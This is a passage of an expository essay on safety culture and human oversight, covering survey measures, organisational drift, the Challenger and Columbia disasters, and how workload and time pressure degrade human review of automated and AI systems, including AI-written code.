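Many organisations measure safety culture with a questionnaire rather than an inspection. The method goes back to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who in 1980 published a 40-item survey of production workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies. It measured what he called safety climate, which is workers' shared perceptions of how much safety matters where they work. Their view of managers' attitudes to safety was among the most important elements. Experienced inspectors tended to rate safety programmes as more effective in companies with better climates.

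Safety climate is what staff say about how much priority safety gets at a given time. Safety culture also includes practices and assumptions that staff may not report or even notice. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes a survey score seem to measure more than it does.

A typical item for overseers might read "My manager would rather miss a deadline than have me skip a check", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The analyst reverses the scores of negatively worded items, averages each person's answers on a theme, and then averages across the team. Before treating the result as the team's climate, the analyst should check that its members agree. A common index compares the spread of their answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

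agreement = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. Suppose ten people on the day shift all answer 4 and ten on the night shift all answer 2. The average is 3, which seems mediocre but harmless. The variance is 1, so the index is 0.5, below the 0.7 that researchers often require. The 20 people don't share a climate, and a report that gave only the average would hide the fact that the night shift expects to get into trouble for checking properly.

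A survey used with this care can show which teams feel pressure, whether that pressure is growing, and whether managers have a more positive view than their staff. Low scores also tend to go with more accidents, though how closely is disputed. Surveys are cheap and can reach a whole workforce, which interviewers are unlikely to do.

A score is much less useful for finding out what staff don't know. The Chernobyl operators apparently believed that the reactor was safe as long as the equivalent of 15 control rods was in the core, regardless of their position. The IAEA called this "far from true". If someone had asked the operators in 1985 whether they understood the safety limits of their work, they could have sincerely said yes, and their plant would have scored well on that question. Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*,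 considers culture powerful because it often affects behaviour "unconsciously". If she is right, questionnaires are least able to measure the most important part of a culture.

Staff who fear for their jobs may also give flattering answers to safety culture questionnaires, so a frightened team could outscore a candid one. The risk grows if managers' bonuses depend on the result. Cram's 2015 doctoral thesis, *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training*, found that academics and people in industry were raising concerns about significant flaws in these questionnaires.

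### Snorre A

In November 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well beneath its Snorre A platform in the North Sea. Gas escaped from the seabed and engulfed the platform, and a spark could have killed everyone on board. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform.

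Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture the year before the blowout. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the survey had any predictive value. He reported in 2009 that the survey had given a largely favourable picture, whereas the investigators found serious failures in planning, risk assessment and compliance with procedures.

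This is a single case, but it shows that a favourable survey can precede a near-catastrophe by about a year, which is reason enough not to rely on such a survey alone. It does not establish that the investigators saw the real culture and the survey failed to detect it. The investigators knew that a disaster had nearly happened and were looking for its causes, and they might have found similar failings on a platform that had had no blowout. The survey also questioned a broad workforce, while the blowout began in one well operation that relatively few people had planned.

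### Does "poor culture" explain anything?

The most serious logical objection is that the concept is circular. Investigators infer from an accident that the culture was poor, then cite the poor culture as a cause of the accident. INSAG came close to this in its 1992 report on Chernobyl, where the operators had left the emergency cooling system disconnected for hours. INSAG accepted that the chief engineer had approved the disconnection and that it had not affected the accident, but still counted it as a sign of poor safety culture. It may well have been one, but it is doubtful that anyone would have concluded this if the test the operators were running had gone smoothly.

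Culture is also a suspect explanation because it has been applied to such different disasters. *Regulating the Intangible*, a study of the Norwegian petroleum industry, notes that investigators have highlighted culture in a Norwegian train accident, the Fukushima meltdown and the 2011 terrorist attacks in Oslo. These events seem to have little in common except that organisations were involved. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) examined how Norway's regulator used the term and warned that calling a culture "poor" can end the search for causes too early. The label may also have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing rules, when staff might have had good reasons for not following them.

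Defenders can answer the charge of circularity by choosing the indicators before anything goes wrong. Some of INSAG's evidence passes this test. An accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type in 1975 had exposed weaknesses in the design, but the operators at Chernobyl never learned its nature or causes. The unrepaired rods were on record from 1983. An inspector could have discovered both facts in 1985 and predicted trouble. This answer supports the concept but not every use of it, and researchers must also count the organisations that show the same bad signs and never have an accident.

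### Whose values, and who pays?

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey argued that talk of safety culture turns attention towards individuals' attitudes and away from power and conflicting interests. An executive gains from a faster schedule, but an overseer may lose her job if she slows it down, whatever her attitude to safety. Managers who ask for shared values overlook this conflict by assuming that everyone in the organisation wants the same thing.

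The Snorre A blowout partly supports her view. Wackers and Coeckelbergh traced it to a culture in which safety-critical work had become tied to optimising business performance. Their account of this "culture" is largely about money.

The official accounts do acknowledge this. In 1991 the IAEA advised plants not to base incentives on output alone and to provide enough staff for people to work without undue haste. But calling safety an "overriding priority" does not settle how much risk is acceptable or how much to spend on reducing it. Somebody has to decide, because a plant that put safety above everything else would never start up. The best way to answer Silbey's objection is to ask who makes that decision, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone who bears the risk can refuse.

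Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written about many industrial disasters, thinks organisations should change structures and practices first, because attitudes tend to follow. A safety chief who reports to the chief executive, and whose bonus does not depend on production, will change what people do sooner than a campaign about values. The example of the doctors supports his view, since washing points helped where persuasion had not.

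INSAG would reply that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, as Bainbridge's operators did when they kept their logs without noticing what the numbers were. That objection is sound, but it does not reverse Hopkins's order. A manager can change a reporting line or a roster this month, and an outsider can check that it has happened, but neither is possible with an assumption that people don't notice they hold.

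### A test to run before the accident

If indicators have to come first, an overseer's organisation needs a short list of them. The table adapts five of INSAG's 1991 questions and adds two about overseers. An assessor can answer most of these questions from records, without asking anyone how committed they feel to safety.

| What to examine | Sign of a weak safety culture |
|---|---|
| Training records | Production regularly displaces scheduled training |
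| Hours and workload | There is no limit, or people exceed it and senior managers never hear |
| Known faults | The backlog is growing, and nobody can explain the oldest entries |
| Concerns from junior staff | They have no route past their own manager, or don't know of one |
| Pay and promotion | Rewards depend on output, and nobody can recall a promotion that turned on safety |
| Occasions when an overseer stopped the machine | Nobody recorded them, or the overseer suffered for it |
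| The last safeguard removed | Nobody independent of the project reviewed the decision |

The assessor should put the same questions to managers and overseers separately. Where their answers differ, Schein's method applies, and the assessor may be able to tell from the records who is right. The assessor should interpret an absence of stops carefully, because it can also mean that the machine made no errors. To check, the assessor can look for errors discovered later and find out whether an overseer had let them pass.

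A single bad answer does not establish a weak culture, because it may reflect another problem, such as poor support in a hospital that is short of radiologists, or production pressure in a rushed launch. Culture shows in how managers respond once they learn of such a problem. For each bad answer, the assessor therefore needs to know the date when somebody with the power to fix the problem first knew of it and the date when they acted. At Ignalina, they knew in 1983 but did not act until after the Chernobyl explosion.

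Uber would have done badly by this standard before the Tempe crash. Its managers had caught drivers breaking the phone rule but still seldom watched the recordings. INSAG had also asked whether an organisation had a senior manager with safety as a prime responsibility, and Uber's test division had none. INSAG published its questions 27 years before the crash, so nobody wrote them to fit it. Choosing which questions to apply afterwards still involves some hindsight, and nobody has established how many bad answers should stop a test programme. But in February 2018, while the cars were still on the road, an assessor could have found both facts in Uber's records.

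## How do schedule and commercial pressure wear down safeguards over time?

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants, wanted to explain how organisations change over time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that competition gradually pushes work towards accidents, even when everyone involved is only doing their normal job. An assessor who visits a company once can miss this change, because the visit only shows how the company works at that time.

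### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Written procedures never settle every detail, so people try different ways of getting through the day, and the work shifts about within the space like a molecule in a gas.

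Work moves in this direction because managers want it to cost less and staff look for ways to do it with less effort. These pressures push the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the safety boundary, even if nobody wants less safety. A safety campaign can push the other way, but Rasmussen thought it would work only for as long as managers kept it up, because the other two pressures never stop.

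A company sees its costs every month and staff know when they are tired, but only an accident shows unambiguously where the safety boundary lies, according to *Going solid*, a paper about hospitals (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005). People would presumably stop in time if they could see the boundary. Because they cannot, organisations set their own limit some distance short of where they think the danger starts. If work goes past that limit and nothing bad happens, people get used to it and the limit moves towards the danger. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin".

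Having several safeguards makes the drift harder to notice. If someone drops one, the others usually still work, so nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely relax precautions then depends on which ones other people have already dropped. Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. He traced the disaster to separate decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and berths. People in different departments were each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could easily see how their decisions would combine. He thought that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another would very likely have caused an accident later.

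### One team's year

A hypothetical team oversees AI agents that maintain a company's computer network. In January, every change the agents propose goes through two reviewers and then a trial run on a copy of the network. Each of these three checks independently catches 80% of dangerous changes. The agents propose one dangerous change every two months, starting in February, and any that gets through takes the network down.

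| Months | Checks | Why the team changed them | Share of dangerous changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Two reviewers and a trial run | | 0.8% |
| April–August | One reviewer and a trial run | The second reviewer had found nothing that the first missed | 4% |
| September–November | One reviewer | Trial runs delayed each release by a day | 20% |
| December | One hurried reviewer, who catches 60% | The company had a year-end deadline | 40% |

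By December a dangerous change is 50 times as likely to get through as it was in January, though no single step increased the risk more than fivefold. Yet the team has a 70% chance of reaching the end of November without an outage. If it does, the manager who approves the December shortcut can truthfully say that the team has been trimming its checks since April without an outage. The team has a 42% chance of reaching the end of the year without one.

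The numbers are invented. They are probably optimistic, because a problem that one reviewer misses is more likely than average to be missed by the next. Managers accept reasons like those in the table every day, and most are good reasons when considered separately.

### Why experience misleads

Suppose a task has a 1% chance of disaster each time someone does it. The chance of 50 clean runs in a row is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. If 100 teams each did this task 50 times, about 60 would have perfect records, and those records would look the same as the records of teams whose work was safe.

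Clean runs are still some evidence of safety. Suppose a manager thinks the risk of failure per run is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The chance of fifty clean runs in a row is 60.5% if the risk is 1%, and 99.5% if it is 0.01%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, fifty clean runs should lower her estimate of the chance that the risk is 1% from 50% to about 38%, a small change for what feels like a long run of success. She would need about 300 clean runs to rule out a 1% risk at the 95% confidence level.

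Even this holds only if all the runs took place under the same conditions. The invented team had three checks in March and only one in December, so its March record is weak evidence of its safety in December. An organisation that cuts back its safeguards while citing its record is relying on evidence from when it had more of them.

People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In the first experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. In a second set of experiments, participants received data about failures, but only some also read a paragraph about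 near misses. Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option and felt that the risk was lower.

These decisions were hypothetical, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain. But the participants included people from NASA, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as students' inexperience. Whether a near miss makes people complacent also seems to depend on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost had. A manager with a deadline has a reason to prefer the first interpretation, because precautions can cause delays.

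### Challenger: drift or gamble?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had not knowingly broken the rules. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, decided that the joint still had enough margin, and took that conclusion through the official reviews. When the next flight came back with slightly worse damage, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because nothing bad has followed.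 Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, had made a similar point. In a passage reprinted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), he wrote that the rings were never designed to erode, so erosion was "a clue that something was wrong", not evidence of safety.

A harsher view is that managers knew about the danger and took the risk. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at temperatures below 53°F (12°C), because cold made the rubber slower to seal the joint. The forecast temperature was far lower. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers, after a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer.

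These accounts call for different remedies. If the managers gambled, NASA could replace them with more scrupulous people. But if Vaughan is right, scrupulous replacements who sat through the same reviews would probably have approved the same flights.

Vaughan better explains the years before the accident, when engineers and managers accepted the damage openly and in writing. The engineers' case on the last evening was also weaker than it looks in hindsight, since gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F. But normalisation explains the last evening less well, because people who had accepted earlier damage were now objecting. That evening, NASA's managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, whereas flight reviews normally required proof that it was safe. Feynman's account allows for both explanations. He thought that when engineering could not keep up with the launch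 schedule, people altered the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could still launch on time.

### Columbia and the countdown to February 2004

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank of *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, part of the fitting that joined the tank to the shuttle. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts.

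NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, and the heat shield was so fragile that pressing it lightly with a thumbnail left a mark. But foam came off the tank on most flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how NASA's response became less strict over time.

| Flight | What happened | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Debris damaged over 300 tiles on the first shuttle flight | Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known |
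| June 1983 | The ramp lost a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam | Logged as an anomaly and closed after staff repaired the tiles |
| June 1992 | Ramp foam came off, and one tile had the largest area of damage yet | One office accepted the risk, while another said there was no safety issue |
| October 2002 | Ramp foam dented a booster rocket | Not logged as an anomaly, unlike every earlier ramp loss that NASA had noticed |

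If NASA logged a problem as an anomaly, it had to fix the problem before the next launch or show that it was no threat. In October 2002, managers responded to a problem by asking for a study of its cause instead of logging it as an anomaly. They set the study's deadline after the next launch, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight as well.

At the review for the next launch, a manager's slides stated that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of not losing foam from the same area at 99%. The board later calculated that the left ramp had lost foam on about 10% of flights. The ramp had lost foam six times before *Columbia*'s last launch, though NASA had overlooked two of those losses. Six safe returns are weak evidence that losing foam was safe. If each loss had carried a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of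 all six flights surviving would still have been 53%.

NASA had a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a shuttle carrying a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it if the launch was delayed. By the late summer of 2002, meeting the deadline meant launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. By December the schedule had no slack left, and managers expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

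Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure, but many of their staff disagreed. Although the board believed the staff, it formally found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about the foam strike in October.

NASA was already describing foam damage as a maintenance issue in 1990, but the Node 2 deadline came out of planning in 2001, so it cannot have started the drift. The deadline better explains what managers did in October 2002. If the next launch had slipped past early December, a crew on the station would have exceeded its 180-day limit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date.

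The evidence from *Columbia*'s flight itself is stronger. Engineers and a manager made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and NASA never obtained any. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, wrote that the October argument for flying "was lousy then and still is", although she had attended the review and had not questioned the argument there. The board found that most of her questions about the foam were about how it would affect the next mission, and that the programme's managers worried mainly about the schedule. In 1988, after debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis*, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm, but its managers did not ask the crew to look for damage at all.

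### Efficiency against thoroughness

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel would see many of these choices as ordinary. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), where ETTO stands for efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, he argued that people can't be as fast and as careful as possible at the same time, so they constantly trade one for the other. A reviewer skips a check because the output looks normal, or because a colleague will look at it later. Such shortcuts usually work, and an organisation that forbade them all would barely function. The same habits produce both the successes and the occasional disaster, so it is misleading to call a shortcut an error only after it has gone wrong. The principle is useful for correcting hindsight, but it gives a manager little help in deciding which shortcuts to forbid. It classes the invented team's first and last cuts alike as trade-offs, although one was much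 more dangerous than the other.

### Can an organisation resist?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. According to Rasmussen, the carrier crews followed formal ranks in quiet periods but switched to a different structure when the pace rose, in which people's duties overlapped heavily so that they could catch each other's mistakes. They had a third structure for emergencies. The researchers had expected the high staff turnover to be a weakness, but it seemed to help because the crews were always teaching and learning. The psychologist Karl Weick, who developed this line of research, emphasised that people in such organisations keep looking for small signs of failure and defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

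In Cook and Rasmussen's account of the three boundaries, high-reliability organisations keep their own limits roughly fixed, and their members share an accurate sense of how close they are to those limits. In less reliable organisations, members' estimates differ and an accident comes as a complete surprise.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Running full can improve a hospital's finances, but Cook and Rasmussen describe a hospital so full that it had become tightly coupled. One patient could not leave the operating theatre because another was in the recovery room, waiting for an intensive care bed. The person in that bed was waiting for a ward bed, and the patient in the ward bed was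 ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital worked like this for about five weeks.

Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent safety record. He found a series of close calls. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to stop them from taking off. Sagan thought that organisations learn too little from such events because people protect themselves from blame, and he concluded that the evidence favoured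 Perrow's theory.

Both sides have trouble proving their case. An organisation with few accidents may be well run or may be one of the lucky 60 in 100, and researchers who choose it for its record cannot easily tell which. A defender of Perrow can reply to any safe record that the accident has not happened yet. Sagan's close calls can be read as evidence of danger or of safety, since the weapons did not go off and some safeguards worked.

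High-reliability studies show that people can maintain demanding standards for years in dangerous work, but it is less clear what they show about companies competing with each other. A navy does not have to undercut a competitor, and it can pay for crew members whose duties overlap. Cook and Rasmussen note that high-reliability organisations are usually regulated, citing commercial aviation and nuclear power. Organisations therefore seem able to resist drift when somebody pays for spare capacity and an outsider can insist on keeping it, but there is much less reason to expect this of a company that has neither.

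### What the model leaves out

Rasmussen's model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how close a team is to the boundary or when it will cross. Cook and Rasmussen call the model descriptive and acknowledge that there was little or no work on finding out where an organisation stands or how fast it is moving. After an accident, an investigator can say that the organisation drifted over the boundary, and if there is no accident, that it has not reached it yet. The invented team was predictable only because the example included figures that a real manager would not have.

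Rasmussen supported the model with examples of disasters, including Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. He blamed them on pressure to be cost-effective in an "aggressive, competitive environment", but that description fits Chernobyl poorly because it was a Soviet power station. A stronger test would compare organisations under similar pressure, including those that had no accident.

Treating pressure as a force also hides the people who apply it. Particular managers at Uber decided within a few weeks to remove the second operator from its test cars, and calling that drift would make it sound like something that happened to them. The model does little to identify who gained from such a decision or who could have refused.

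Rasmussen's remedy was to show people where the boundary is and give them practice in working near it. He was wary of just adding a wider margin, because people tend to use it up, as some drivers did when cars got anti-lock brakes. But the shuttle programme had a clear written rule that the tank must not shed debris. The tank shed debris on the first flight and the shuttle still landed safely, so people became less likely to treat a breach of the rule as a warning. Nobody knew how far the rule could be broken before foam would destroy a shuttle.

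## What do time pressure, workload and thin staffing do to the person checking?

When an organisation drops safeguards to save time or money, the remaining checkers usually have more to check. Each can read only so much in a shift, and simple arithmetic gives some idea of what happens when the work exceeds that limit.

### Four minutes or twenty seconds

Suppose a reviewer checks an AI system's decisions. A full check takes four minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a glance takes 20 seconds and catches 20%. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, she can fully check 120 decisions. If she has to clear 400, she has time for about 95 full checks and must glance at the rest.

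| Items in the shift | Full checks | Glances | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 90% |
| 200 | 113 | 87 | 60% |
| 400 | 95 | 305 | 37% |
| 800 | 58 | 742 | 25% |
| 1,440 | 0 | 1,440 | 20% |

If 2% of the items are wrong, she misses about one error every four shifts when she has 120 items per shift, and about five errors every shift when she has 400. Her workload has slightly more than tripled, but she misses about 20 times as many errors. Her manager may see only that she now clears 400 items a day. Hiring a second reviewer to split the work would raise the proportion of errors caught to 60%, and checking every item fully would take four people.

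She could do better by choosing which items to check. If she could pick out 95 items that contained half of the errors, she would catch 55% of all errors with no extra time. But people in a hurry don't always choose the items most likely to contain errors. In the workshops where people had about 15 seconds for each AI-graded answer, Faas and colleagues found that some participants liked to concentrate on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, while others preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

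These figures are invented, and they assume that work and danger are spread evenly through the shift, when in fact the two often peak together. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices as well as doing his ordinary job. He is busiest when the boat is near the surface in crowded waters, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. They have not yet tested whether such conditions make people worse at reviewing alerts, but if they do, an organisation that staffs for the average workload will have too few people when the danger is greatest.

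### When watching is only one of the jobs

Most overseers have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers use a simple flight simulation in half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to notice it themselves.

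Volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, where people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they detected the failures well whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

This suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. Someone doing three tasks at once takes time from the one that seems to need the least attention, and automation that fails at a steady rate gives her little reason to look again. The volunteers were not professional pilots and faced no consequences for missing a fault, so the exact percentages may not apply in a real cockpit. The result is still relevant to decisions such as Uber's to have its safety drivers operate a tablet as well as watch the road.

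### Does hurry make people trust the machine more?

In *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure* (2009), Stephen Rice and David Keller found that people followed an automated aid more when they had to answer quickly. This improved their results when the aid was very reliable.

Higher overall accuracy can hide a failure of oversight. Suppose some software is right 95% of the time and a hurried person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she accepts everything the software proposes, 95% of the final decisions are correct, but she catches none of its errors. An employer judging whether an overseer is useful should therefore look at how many of the software's errors she corrects.

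Other experiments have found more complicated effects. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used the help and which kinds were most useful. People who generally relied too much on the AI also used the various kinds of help differently from people who did not.

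Professionals may react differently again. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them more severe, because the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice.

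With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. All of these studies also used short tasks, and a countdown on a screen is not much like a backlog that lasts for months. They support only the conclusion that time pressure can increase reliance on a machine, though not for everyone or in every task.

There is more straightforward evidence that hurrying makes people miss things, at least in radiology. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read abdominal and pelvic scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 10% of cases at normal speed and 26.6% at the faster speed. This was a pilot study and involved no AI, but radiologists do the same task when they check a machine's reading.

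Hanna and colleagues (2018) found similar evidence in a much larger study of 2.9 million radiological examinations, where errors were associated with longer and busier shifts. Busy shifts may differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients, so this study cannot isolate the effect of workload as the small experiment could.

### Alerts that nobody accepts

Many overseers see only what an automated system flags. This saves time if the alerts are good, but hospital staff override a large share of theirs. People usually blame this on "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two explanations. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, or they may gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

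In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

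Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Seeing more patients or having more visits made no detectable difference. Clinicians also did not become less responsive to new reminders as the months passed, which counts against the idea that they got used to them. An earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial.

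So the number of visits a clinician handled mattered less than how much clutter came with each visit. However, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit that pattern. The study also compared clinicians without randomly assigning alerts, so patients with complicated conditions may explain part of the result. Nobody judged which alerts deserved acceptance, so the study can't separate mistakes from correct dismissals of irrelevant, repeated reminders.

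Someone who receives too many alerts may dismiss an important one along with the rest. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on monitoring patients, counted 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff at some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off because earlier experience had shown that the fatigue was unsustainable. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else.

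In signal detection terms, people who receive many false alerts come to require stronger evidence before they act. They may still be able to recognise a real emergency, but they no longer look closely enough to do so. A company that adds more alerts after one is missed is likely to make this worse.

### Twice the code for each reviewer

AI tools have created the same problem in software by letting programmers produce code faster than their colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

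The company roughly met the goal after ten months. Its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
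| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, partly because the total also grew. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. We would expect this if people can read only a fixed amount carefully and glance at the rest. But a reviewer may also approve silently after reading carefully and finding no problems, and the records don't show which happened.

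Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The volume of code therefore explains the decline in review better than blind trust in the AI does. Part of the decline was deliberate, because the company began routing some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

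The usual measures of quality barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote reports a drop from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than to submit a new feature.

This may be because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because human review never caught many serious faults in the first place. There may also be faults that nobody has found yet, since a team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Their study establishes that people checked less, but not whether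 this did any harm. It also covers only one company, which had an unusually generous budget for AI tools.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help received no explicit review before they were closed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project reviewed almost everything before merging it, whether people or AI agents had written it. Differences like this can arise from how researchers count, because a few very large projects can dominate a total but barely affect the median. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written changes in 332 active repositories had review rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower than other changes, but there was no consistent gap when contributors were weighted equally.

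Projects that skip reviews appear to choose which ones to skip. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, such projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. They seem to reserve limited attention for changes where a mistake would matter more, although a bad test can let later bugs through.

Automated monitoring of AI agents has the same limit. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. If the monitoring system flags a possible violation, a person still has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, and that takes time and knowledge of banking.

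### Überlingen: one controller, two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Controllers at the Swiss company Skyguide in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest. Skyguide's managers had tolerated this for years during quiet hours at night. The other controller was working at two workstations with separate radio frequencies. Technicians were maintaining the radar system, so the display that normally warned of conflicts was unavailable. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup line was faulty.

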